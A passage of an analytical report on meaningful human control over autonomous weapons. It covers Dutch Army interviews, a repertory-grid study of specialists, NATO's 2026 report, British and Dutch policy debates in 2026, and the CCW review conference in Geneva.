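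The interviewees found no satisfactory person to hold responsible if the weapon does something unforeseeable. One asked whether it should be the programmers, the company or the commander, and pointed out that a single weapon may contain software from several companies. Another thought criminal law depends on making the guilty suffer, and said that "with an autonomous system, you cannot exact retribution". The state could pay reparations, but this interviewee did not think that would amount to justice.

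Schipper's conclusion that it is impossible to isolate a single responsible person is too sweeping. A commander who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon may be guilty of recklessness, as AIV/CAVV had explained. The problem Schipper describes arises when the commander had good reason to trust a weapon that then failed, and it can also arise when a conventional missile has a hidden fault. Autonomous weapons differ in how often a commander may have to rely on behaviour that nobody can fully explain.

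One interviewee said that nobody can guarantee recognition software will always work, but the organisation can test it thoroughly and decide openly how much risk to accept, "so that the soldier in the field can rely on it". The commander would then be responsible for the decision to use the weapon, and the organisation for the quality of the tests.

### The checks that seem workable

Schipper found that the framework helped locate weaknesses but not fix them. The Glass Box checks seemed workable for rules that an outsider can verify, such as staying inside an area, waiting for confirmation before firing, breaking off when confidence is low and keeping a complete log. After the road patrol, an investigator could find out where the drone fired and whether the commander had given permission.

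The same log would not show whether the drone had correctly classified three people as fighters. That depends on how reliable the recognition software is in such terrain, which engineers have to test beforehand. Schipper therefore added technical preparation before use as a third weak point, alongside the two that Verdiesen had identified. It may be the most important of the three, because a commander who sets limits in advance relies on it completely.

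A military programmer wanted neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, to recognise objects in the camera image. Fixed rules would then determine whether the weapon may fire, because people can read such rules afterwards and see why it fired. The programmer feared that a trained network might mistake a school bus for a tank because the headlights were alike. However, an enemy who works out the fixed rules can deliberately trigger or avoid an attack.

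The rules also need a threshold. Interviewees asked whether a weapon should fire at a recognition score of 97% or 99%, and what such a number meant. An invented example shows why they were right to ask. Suppose that software recognises 99% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of civilians, and that 10 fighters and 990 civilians use a road. The share of flagged people who really are fighters is

(0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 990) = 0.5

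so half of the people it flags are civilians. People who aim rifles at a patrol are far more likely to be fighters than people who merely use the road, and the same software would make fewer false accusations among them. A commander who knows only the score cannot tell how often the weapon will be wrong.

Autonomous weapons might improve oversight after an attack. Soldiers forget things, and some hesitate to report a comrade. One interviewee recalled the Dutch air strike on Hawija in Iraq in 2015, which killed dozens of civilians. The first report listed civilian harm as "none" when it should have been "unknown". A drone's camera and log would give investigators a fuller record, which they could replay in a simulation. But a loitering munition destroys its log along with the target, so interviewees suggested sending a second drone to film the attack.

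### Where the army was not ready

Dutch policy depends on the commander knowing how the weapon will behave and on a weapon review having tested it against the law. Interviewees said the army could not yet be sure of either. Engineers need separate sets of images to train and test recognition software, because it can do well on the images it was trained on and fail on new ones. One interviewee said the army had "so little data" that it could not do both properly.

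Companies often own the data and software. Some interviewees wanted the army to own both, and one would refuse to buy a system if the manufacturer could not show how the system reached its decisions. That would be a strong safeguard, but the army needs people who can judge the manufacturer's answer, and interviewees said it had very few who understood both programming and military operations. The ministry's procurement organisation also handled nearly all contact with industry, so soldiers who discovered a fault might have no direct way to discuss it with the engineers.

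Software updates make the weapon review harder because the committee examines a weapon for a particular kind of use, and new software can change what the weapon recognises and when it fires. Schipper found no formal rule on which updates require a new review. Officials were discussing whether legal advisers in operational units could learn to carry out quick reviews. One interviewee warned that otherwise an improved version might go unused because only one or two people could approve it.

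## How military and technical specialists define human control, 2025 to 2026

Two people can endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about a weapon, because the phrase does not specify which qualities of the weapon matter. One may ask whether anybody can stop the attack, and the other whether the attack could kill people. Neither specialists nor governments have settled the question. Three researchers from Dutch and Australian institutions interviewed twelve specialists between March and May 2024 and published the results in 2025. No single quality came up in all twelve interviews. In January 2026 NATO released a research group's report that described human control more exactly, but its sample requirements left the people running each weapons project to decide how much control was enough.

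Neither source shows what soldiers think, because only one of the twelve interviewees came from the military and the NATO group was mostly scientists.

### Comparing weapons three at a time

If the researchers had simply asked for a definition of human control, they would probably have heard the phrases that each specialist already used in print. They used a repertory grid instead, a technique that the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955 to study how different people see the world. It works in four steps:

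1. The interviewer presents three examples and asks which two are alike and different from the third.
2. The interviewee names the quality that separates them, and its opposite.
3. They repeat this with other sets of three until the interviewee has no new qualities to add.
4. The interviewee rates every example on every quality, from 1 at one end to 5 at the other.

The specialists practised by comparing animals. For example, someone shown a cat, a dog and an elephant might pair the cat with the dog because both make suitable pets, and would then rate how suitable a fish is as a pet.

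In the invented grid below, two specialists compare a drone that a crew flies remotely, a munition that searches for radars, and a small drone that searches for a particular face. The first pairs the munition with the face-searching drone, because nobody can control either after launch. The second pairs the two drones, because both can attack people.

| Quality | 1 means | 5 means | Remotely flown drone | Radar munition | Face-searching drone |
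|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of control (first specialist) | Continuous | Only before launch | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Target (second specialist) | Equipment | People | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Both could sincerely say they want meaningful human control. The first might reject the radar munition, while the second might accept it. Both would reject the face-searching drone, but for different reasons, so discussing that weapon alone would not reveal their disagreement.

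People can also disagree when they judge a weapon by the same quality. If both specialists cared most about predictability, one might trust the munition's library of radar signals and the other might not. They could also give the munition the same rating but disagree about whether that rating was good enough.

### Twelve specialists and eight systems

Four of the twelve specialists worked in engineering and AI, four in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), three in philosophy and one in the military. All came from the Netherlands or Australia and had more than ten years' experience. The researchers did not say which country the military specialist came from or report the answers by profession. Even if they had, one military specialist could not have shown how military views differ from those of engineers or philosophers.

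The specialists compared eight systems:

- a car
- the Reaper, a large armed drone flown remotely by a pilot and a sensor operator
- an anti-radar munition much like the Harpy
- a hypothetical mini-drone that recognises a person's face and kills that person
- a robot that carries out written instructions through a large language model
- a humanlike robot teammate from science fiction
- a computer virus modelled on Stuxnet, which attacked uranium centrifuges
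- an AI agent that spreads propaganda on social media

The twelve grids contained 156 qualities and 1,248 ratings. Many qualities expressed the same idea in different words, so the researchers grouped 111 of them by hand into 17 shared qualities. They set aside 19 others because their meaning was unclear. The remaining 26 each came from only one person.

When interviewers asked specialists to compare the systems "from a perspective of control", the specialists most often named autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control, and whether the system has a physical body or exists only as software. The interviewers did not ask how much each quality mattered to control, so the counts show which qualities came to mind but not how strongly the specialists tied each one to human control.

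Specialists who named the same quality did not always rate the systems alike on it. On average across the eight systems, ratings varied most on team membership, trust, moral sensitivity and training. The first two concern how people and machines interact, and specialists could reach opposite conclusions about this. Some thought talking to the language-model robot or the robot teammate kept people closely involved in its decisions. Others thought the instructions could be so broad that nobody would notice what they allowed the robot to do.

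To measure how far the specialists' vocabularies overlapped, the researchers took every pair of specialists and divided the number of qualities both had named by the number that either had named. If two people each name ten qualities and share three, they have named 17 different ones between them, and the overlap is

3 / 17 ≈ 0.18

The average over all pairs was also about 0.18, where 1 would mean identical lists. The researchers had no comparable figure from another field, so they could not tell whether this was unusually low.

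The result may exaggerate how much specialists disagree. They rated the systems on qualities they had thought of themselves, plus one on morality that the interviewers added to every grid. A philosopher who never mentioned training may have considered it obviously necessary. The result is good evidence that specialists initially think of different qualities, but weaker evidence that they would still disagree after hearing one another's lists.

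The researchers also mapped how design choices affect one another. A weapon that has to stay hidden can send few radio signals, so it needs more autonomy, which affects how much its operator knows about the situation. An armed force that wants a munition to be both covert and constantly supervised may therefore have to compromise between the two.

### Two similar weapons

When the researchers combined all the ratings statistically, the anti-radar munition and the face-recognising drone came out close together. This is unsurprising because a person tells each what to look for and cannot recall either after launch. Yet on average the specialists rated the drone the second most morally wrong of the eight systems, after the propaganda agent.

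Some objected to the drone because they thought its facial recognition was too unreliable. Others saw no fundamental difference between it and the anti-radar munition. Better software might satisfy the first group, but not someone who opposes any autonomous weapon that targets people, as the Red Cross does. The drone came from *Slaughterbots*, a film made to warn against such weapons, which may have made it look worse than a plain description would have.

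Specialists' opinions on what was morally permissible varied widely, and many said they needed to know more, such as how engineers had tested the software and under what conditions it would be used. Verdiesen's survey of Dutch defence staff had left out much the same information. Fuller descriptions would probably have removed some of the disagreement.

The researchers concluded that the debate about human control needs a shared vocabulary. That would help people who mean different things by "control", but it would do little to resolve a disagreement over whether any machine should search for a human face.

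### The NATO group's description of control

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), which coordinates defence research among the allies, released a report on meaningful human control on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. A task group of the STO's Human Factors and Medicine Panel wrote the report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. The report is research and does not bind member states.

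Boardman and McNeish, two scientists at Britain's Dstl, describe the group's work in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, based on a 2024 draft. Boardman was a member of the group. They name fifteen members from seven countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. Most worked for research institutes or universities, and one had also helped conduct the repertory grid interviews.

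The group's working description of control is that people can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", either to achieve an effect or to prevent an unwanted one. This does not require a person to approve each attack. It builds on six dimensions from an earlier NATO team, all of them matters of degree. The loitering munition that searches farmland for armoured vehicles can illustrate them:

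| What people need | While the radio link works | After the enemy jams it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The operator can allow or call off each dive | Nobody can |
| Means of changing the munition's behaviour | An abort command and the limits set before launch | Only the limits |
| Time to decide | Perhaps half a minute for each target | Only the time before launch |
| Understanding of the situation | Live images and what was known at launch | Only what was known at launch |
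| Understanding of the system | Training, test results and the munition's current status | Training and test results |
| Ability to predict what it will do | Test results, checked against live images | Test results alone |

Jamming deprives the operator of any choice, but the commander still knows much of what they knew about the munition. An officer who considers the first row of the table essential would want the munition to break off. Another, who cares most about prediction, might let it continue if the tests were good and the farmland was empty. The officers can use the table to identify what they disagree about, but not to decide who is right.

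Boardman and McNeish write that when jamming, speed or sheer numbers make live supervision impossible, people may have to exercise control beforehand, which requires them to anticipate the moral and legal problems that could arise. They also warn of "nominal" control, where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame, and has too little time or understanding to change anything.

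### How the methods of control fit together

The report presents 17 possible methods of keeping control, including design guidelines, ways to measure how well operators understand a situation, and training for organisations. According to Nordic Defence Sector's summary of NATO's press release, there is broad agreement that human control is necessary, but views differ on what it involves in practice. The group found no solution that would work everywhere.

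The group related the methods to one another using a "holistic bowtie model" from an earlier book chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). Six of the chapter's ten authors are on Boardman and McNeish's list of the group's members. The model starts with a person and a machine working together and places them within ever larger systems, from organisations and societies up to the global environment. It also connects control with ideas such as ability, authority, responsibility and accountability.

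Decisions at one level can undo control at another. For example, a ministry may require an abort button and engineers may build a good one, but it will be of little use if the army trains so few operators that each has to watch twenty munitions. An inspector who examined only the weapon or only the ministry's policy would miss the problem. The Dutch oversight framework, which Boardman and McNeish call perhaps the most comprehensive in the literature, rests on a similar idea.

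From the group's work, they derive tasks for the people involved at each stage:

- **Designers** decide which functions the machine performs and which a person keeps. They have to test with real users whether the display lets people understand the system and predict what it will do.
- **Commanders** decide where, when and how to use the system, and set limits on its area, duration and behaviour, as well as the conditions under which it must abort. They need training in what it can and cannot do.
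- **Operators** monitor the system and intervene where that is possible. They need similar training and a way to report that they have lost control.

After a mission, an armed force should review how people used the system as well as how the technology performed. Boardman and McNeish think this is especially important when engineers have retrained the software or the force has moved it to a new environment.

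The group also drafted sample requirements that a ministry could put in a contract. One requires the system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with a figure it can test. Engineers could use a simulator to measure how often operators mistake combine harvesters for tanks when they have five seconds to look and when they have thirty. This approach makes the disagreement over "meaningful" easier to measure, but tests cannot determine how many such mistakes are acceptable, so someone still has to choose the figure.

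Boardman and McNeish leave two other problems open. Several systems that are each under control may interact in ways nobody predicted, so that people lose control of the group. And if the surroundings or software change during an operation, the force has to reassess control quickly in the field. The Dutch Army interviewees had already doubted that the weapon review could keep up with software updates.

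### A Dutch reservist on where people are needed

In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* (2025), Marcel Scherrenburg asks at which points in military decision-making a person is indispensable. He is an engineer, a reservist in the Dutch army and a former member of NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence. The paper draws on published research and the centre's discussions, and contains no survey of his colleagues.

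He divides a headquarters' work into connecting people and sensors, collecting information, deciding, and carrying out the decision. AI can help with all four, for example by translating messages, finding patterns in sensor data, simulating plans and making air strikes more accurate. He would give machines the predictable tasks that involve a lot of data, and keep strategic, ethical and crisis decisions for people. How much a machine may decide depends on the impact of the decision at that moment. He writes that the final decision to use lethal force against enemy troops "should not be handed over to machines".

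Scherrenburg accepts that a missile defence system may launch interceptors by itself, because delay could be fatal and the target is a missile. Elsewhere in the paper he uses missile defence as an example of operators making the final launch decision, but some systems can work either way. The munition over farmland is a harder case because the armoured vehicles it targets have crews. As with Germany's formula, the final decision could mean the order to launch or the decision to dive on a particular vehicle. He doesn't say which, though he describes, without objecting, armed drones that act alone under human supervision.

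Scherrenburg also sees a need for human judgement well before any attack. Staff who build a picture of the battlefield have to filter the data, and they may filter out something vital. He asks whether an AI tool can make that selection or whether people should. If the software leaves a school off the map, for example, the commander who approves a strike cannot take the school into account.

Scherrenburg concedes that people make worse decisions under stress, sometimes catastrophically. Beldon had used the same weakness to argue for machines that might one day decide to kill. Scherrenburg would rather select and train people who stay calm under pressure and understand both the AI and military strategy. Such training may well reduce errors caused by fear, but not those caused by a lack of time.

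## Pressure to loosen human control in 2026

In 2026, politicians' main reasons for relaxing human control over weapons included operators' lack of time, which training cannot fix, and the expectation that Russia would not wait for human approval. A British minister said the armed forces must be able to take the human out of the loop, and a Dutch member of parliament warned against naivety about human control. In November, Russia and the United States kept a UN conference from starting treaty negotiations. Military experience entered these debates mostly through the lessons politicians drew from the war in Ukraine.

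### The British review of regulation

The British review began on 20 February with a call for evidence, the Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026). Its six questions were mostly meant for industry, and none was about approving or supervising attacks. The ministry asked whether regulation had used up respondents' time or money, kept them out of the market or obstructed their trials. The Financial Times later mentioned the review in a report on officials who wanted human involvement to be optional, which could give the impression that the ministry was reviewing who decides to attack.

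Human control could still come up, because the review covers safety and operational rules at every stage up to deployment. The Ministry of Defence also invited examples of any other policy that added time or cost, so a manufacturer could complain that a required abort link makes its munition too expensive. But Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, described a narrower purpose in July, saying the ministry wanted to ease the burden on industry and encourage innovation, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told* (2026).

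In April, an MP asked Pollard whether the armed forces could legally require AI companies to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations. He restated the existing rule that the ministry would not develop or use autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2026).

The call for evidence added to the confusion over definitions. It described autonomous systems as those that can sense, decide and act "with some degree of independent decision making". This includes the Harpy and probably a supply robot that only chooses its own route, whereas the ministry's directive on AI, JSP 936, uses "autonomous" only for systems that act on high-level goals.

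### Carns on taking the human out of the loop

In late May, after a drone industry summit in Riga, Britain's armed forces minister Al Carns, a former Marine, told the Financial Times that he always wanted a human in the loop. But he said Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. He pointed out that some British missiles could already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. He insisted that his view was consistent with government policy and that Britain would stick to its strict rules.

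He was largely right about the policy. Since 2022 it has required human involvement suited to the context, and setting a weapon's limits beforehand can count as involvement, so a weapon can comply even if nobody approves or supervises it during the attack. The 2022 policy contains no principle that humans must always choose the targets, although the newspaper described Carns and others as questioning one. Before he added the exception, Carns's statement that there must always be a human in the loop was, if anything, stricter than the policy.

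Human approval of each attack was already optional. The officials who wanted human involvement to be optional may also have wanted to remove the need for people to set limits, which Pollard had ruled out a month earlier.

Carns also did not say who would decide that removing the human was "required". In the case of the loitering munition that searches farmland for armoured vehicles, the commander could check that the farms are empty and decide before launch that the munition may continue if the enemy jams the link. Or the manufacturer could program every munition of that type to continue whenever it loses contact. Nobody would approve the dive in either case, but only in the first would a person have considered whether this particular flight should continue without contact.

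His military background may have made his remarks more persuasive, but the reasons the newspaper reported were about the enemy, not his own service. He was also a politician whom some saw as an outside candidate for prime minister. His view is therefore weak evidence of what serving Marines think.

### The Defence Investment Plan

The UK government published *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) on 30 June. The plan allocated more than £5 billion over four years to autonomous systems, including up to 24 armed drones that will fly alongside Apache helicopters by 2030. In a press release, *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* (2026), the government said these drones would carry out precision strikes and the army would get more loitering munitions.

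The government did not specify in the plan's sections on autonomy and AI who would approve a strike. It called both minehunting equipment and fighter jets "autonomous", so readers cannot tell from the word alone whether a machine will select targets.

The plan's £1.8 billion Digital Targeting Web may affect human control more than any single drone. It is meant to connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" (mostly weapons) so British forces can strike faster than an enemy. The government did not say whether a decider would be an officer or a program. British troops in Estonia already use a related army system, Project ASGARD, which shortens the time they need to detect a target, decide and strike.

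If the software saves ten minutes by sending a drone's pictures straight to headquarters, the officer who decides can spend some of that time studying the pictures. But if commanders expect a decision within seconds of the pictures arriving, the officer may do little more than press a button. The NATO research group's proposal to write a minimum decision time into contracts would address this, but the government's description of ASGARD does not include one.

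The government promised "clear policy frameworks" on dependable AI and its responsible use, which it called critical to keeping the trust of its own people and of society. Those frameworks could include a change to the rule on human involvement. It is uncertain how far later ministers will follow the plan, because Britain had three defence secretaries that summer. John Healey resigned, Dan Jarvis launched the plan, and Wes Streeting then replaced Jarvis, according to *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. Andy Burnham also replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

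Burnham continued to invest in military AI. On 24 August he signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. This may be the most direct way soldiers' experience entered British plans that year. But the data will be more useful for recognising tanks than for learning whether operators had enough time to refuse a shot or wanted more.

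### The Dutch debate and the letter on decision support

Dutch politicians had discussed the same pressure in January, when two parliamentary committees questioned ministers about cyber defence and military AI, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026). Erkens, of the liberal-conservative VVD, praised the focus on human control but warned against naivety. He said that Russia and Ukraine were both using AI to guide loitering munitions in the last stretch of flight, which gets them past jamming, and that the trend was towards automatic target selection. He cited a warning from the German company Helsing that swarms able to decide faster than any human might be only months away, and asked whether the Netherlands was restricting its own companies while Russia carried on.

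Van Lanschot, of the Christian Democrats (CDA), took the opposite position, saying that AI must never fully replace human judgement, least of all over life and death. He later said that his party's position requires a human in the loop. Taken literally, that requirement is stricter than Dutch policy, which has never required a person to approve every attack.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Erkens that there was no specific international law on military AI and that Dutch companies faced no more specific legislation than the country's opponents did. If so, the government had little to loosen. He still wanted international agreements. He expected opponents to break them, but other countries could then hold those opponents to account and perhaps impose sanctions. He did not want the rules to limit the Netherlands so much that it fell behind. His answer on AI did not mention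 the ban on fully autonomous weapons that Dutch ministers had proposed in 2022.

Brekelmans's point about accountability partly answers Erkens's worry. A rule can be useful even if Russia ignores it, much as a treaty banning chemical weapons makes it easier for countries to condemn a chemical attack. But the minister also acknowledged that a few like-minded countries could easily write down something that the players who matter would disregard.

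On 29 June, the Dutch government presented parliament with a defence white paper and a letter about AI decision support, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2026). According to the letter, the white paper gives digital warfare a prominent place, with data-driven decisions, autonomous systems and AI replacing traditional command structures. The state secretary, Boswijk, called decision-support software the backbone of every mission. He wrote that the armed forces would keep using software from the American company Palantir until a European system was ready, which he expected around mid-2028. Dutch officials were discussing a joint programme with Germany, France, Britain and Norway.

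Boswijk listed three safeguards for the time until then. Only screened Palantir employees with Dutch nationality may access the network, all data stay in the Netherlands, and the company's staff take no part in operations. These measures keep a foreign supplier from gaining too much influence. They do not help an officer decide whether to believe the software's list of targets, and the letter does not discuss human control over the decisions the software supports. Decision-support software falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because it does not fire anything, but it can determine what a commander knows when approving an attack.

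### Enemy behaviour and speed

Carns and Erkens made much the same argument. An enemy such as Russia will use weapons that need no human approval, which can react faster and keep working despite radio jamming. An army that always waits for a person to approve will therefore lose fights it could have won, so it needs such weapons too.

Some evidence suggests that autonomous weapons are in use. The Financial Times reported that Russia's Lancet drones are thought to strike autonomously, though it is unclear how far people are involved. Ukraine's Saker Scout searches for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. Cole and Wilkinson note that a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in that war of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. But activists quoted by ABC News said that armed forces had used such drones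 only in select instances and had not yet adopted them widely.

The argument from speed is strongest for defence against many attackers at once. Suppose that forty small drones fly towards a base at 40 metres a second and that its radar detects them 4 kilometres away. They will arrive in

4,000 / 40 = 100 seconds

If an operator has 100 seconds to stop forty drones and needs five seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only twenty, and the other twenty drones get through even if every shot hits. An operator who supervises the guns and intervenes only when something looks wrong does not delay the other shots.

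British policy already allows this arrangement. Dutch ministers consider the Goalkeeper and Patriot systems vital, and both can engage targets faster than people can approve each one. The possibility of a swarm attack is therefore a good reason to keep these policies, but not to loosen them.

Five seconds matter much less for the munition over farmland, which may be able to circle for half an hour. Jamming is the more serious problem there, because it may leave only a choice between attacking without approval and not attacking. Erkens's example of guidance over the last stretch does not settle that case if an operator has already picked the target, because a government could accept such guidance and still forbid a munition to keep searching for a target on its own.

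The enemy's disregard for rules is a weaker reason to loosen human control. It puts a law-abiding army at a disadvantage only if the forbidden weapon works better than the permitted ones. Copinger-Symes told the House of Lords in 2023 that Britain did not need autonomous weapons to counter autonomous weapons. An army still has duties towards civilians even if its enemy ignores them. The argument is most convincing where jamming has cut every link, enemy vehicles are advancing and the civilians have left.

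### Foreseeability and responsibility

The Financial Times reported that no British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, warned the newspaper that doing so could still put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

These three are connected because commanders can only guard against harm they can foresee, and the Dutch Army interviewees had already thought it unfair to blame commanders for harm they could not. If the weapon selects the target, the commander has to predict before launch what it will do in whatever situations arise. The less predictable the weapon is, the harder it is to protect civilians and to hold anyone responsible afterwards.

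An accident in Latvia shows how this could work. On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones struck a Latvian oil facility. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that, under one theory discussed in the Latvian military, the drones had been aimed at a Russian oil facility but locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly because of jamming.

If that theory is right, the drones attacked a different target from the one a person had chosen. The first commander to whom this happened might reasonably say that nobody could have known, but the accident made the next one foreseeable. A commander who later launched the same drones near the same border would have to choose another route, fit the drones with a geographical limit that works without satellite navigation, or accept the blame.

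How well commanders can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do depends partly on how well armed forces record what goes wrong. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), a commentary for Action on Armed Violence, criticised the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it planned more autonomous targeting. If the criticism is right, British commanders will have less evidence than they should about how such weapons perform around civilians.

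Someone who shares Carns's view could reply that human approval does not guarantee much either. Cole and Wilkinson describe an American strike on a school during the 2026 war with Iran. The strike allegedly relied on outdated data, and an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target without human overseers noticing the mistake. If these reports are correct, human oversight did not protect the school. But investigators could at least ask the overseers what they had checked and how long they had looked.

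Dorsey's reply means that those who want to remove the human need more than good test results under normal conditions, though it does not show that removing the human is always unlawful. Carns wanted the option for moments when a person cannot respond in time or at all, and jamming is one likely cause. Engineers would have to show that the weapon is predictable under jamming, when its behaviour is probably hardest to predict.

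### The review conference in Geneva

The parties to the CCW met from 16 to 21 November to review the treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority of states supported a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen wanted it within a year. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants binding rules, and his account is unusually detailed about how the text changed.

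The CCW decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other states carried on informally to get round its veto. The United States, whose defence department had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines.

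Supporters of a treaty then gave up one element after another to keep both countries on board. The table follows Løvold's account.

| Stage | Text under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | States had put every operative part in brackets, as not yet agreed |
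| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | The text would mostly specify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | It no longer had to be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions | The legal force was left open |
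| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. Stanciuc reports that Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The larger European countries were less ambitious from the start or became so during the week. France wanted a "hybrid" document with binding and non-binding parts, although it had earlier favoured a CCW protocol. Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol, although it had told the other parties in 2024 that it was working towards an effective prohibition. Both positions may have been attempts at compromise, since the French idea closely resembles Friday night's draft. They concerned the legal form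 of an agreement and did not change what either country requires of its own commanders.

Two EU diplomats listed Britain among the states that resisted binding rules, along with the United States, Israel, Turkey, Japan and South Korea. In October, an MP had asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office's answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), mentioned a UN resolution, work within NATO and a series of conferences on responsible military AI. It referred to "practical risk-reduction measures" but did not mention the Geneva talks, which were a month away.

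The decision commits states to less than its wording might suggest. A group of government experts will work on an instrument and report back in 2028. This is slightly more than its previous mandate, which was to draft only "elements of an instrument". But Russia or the United States can veto any sentence of the new text. Even if the experts agree on a text, it would bind no one until a later CCW meeting adopted it as a protocol, and either country could prevent that too. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but she conceded to ABC News that one could see the glass as half empty.

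ABC News and Løvold quote diplomats, campaigners and academics on the result, but no serving officers. The decision requires no European government to change its rules before 2028, so British and Dutch officers will still depend on their own ministries for guidance.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to negotiate them outside the CCW. Those states could then proceed without Russian or American consent and include the limits on time, area and targets that several European governments already favour. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. Joining would be a difficult choice for Estonia or Finland, because their officers might have to follow rules that Russia had refused to accept.
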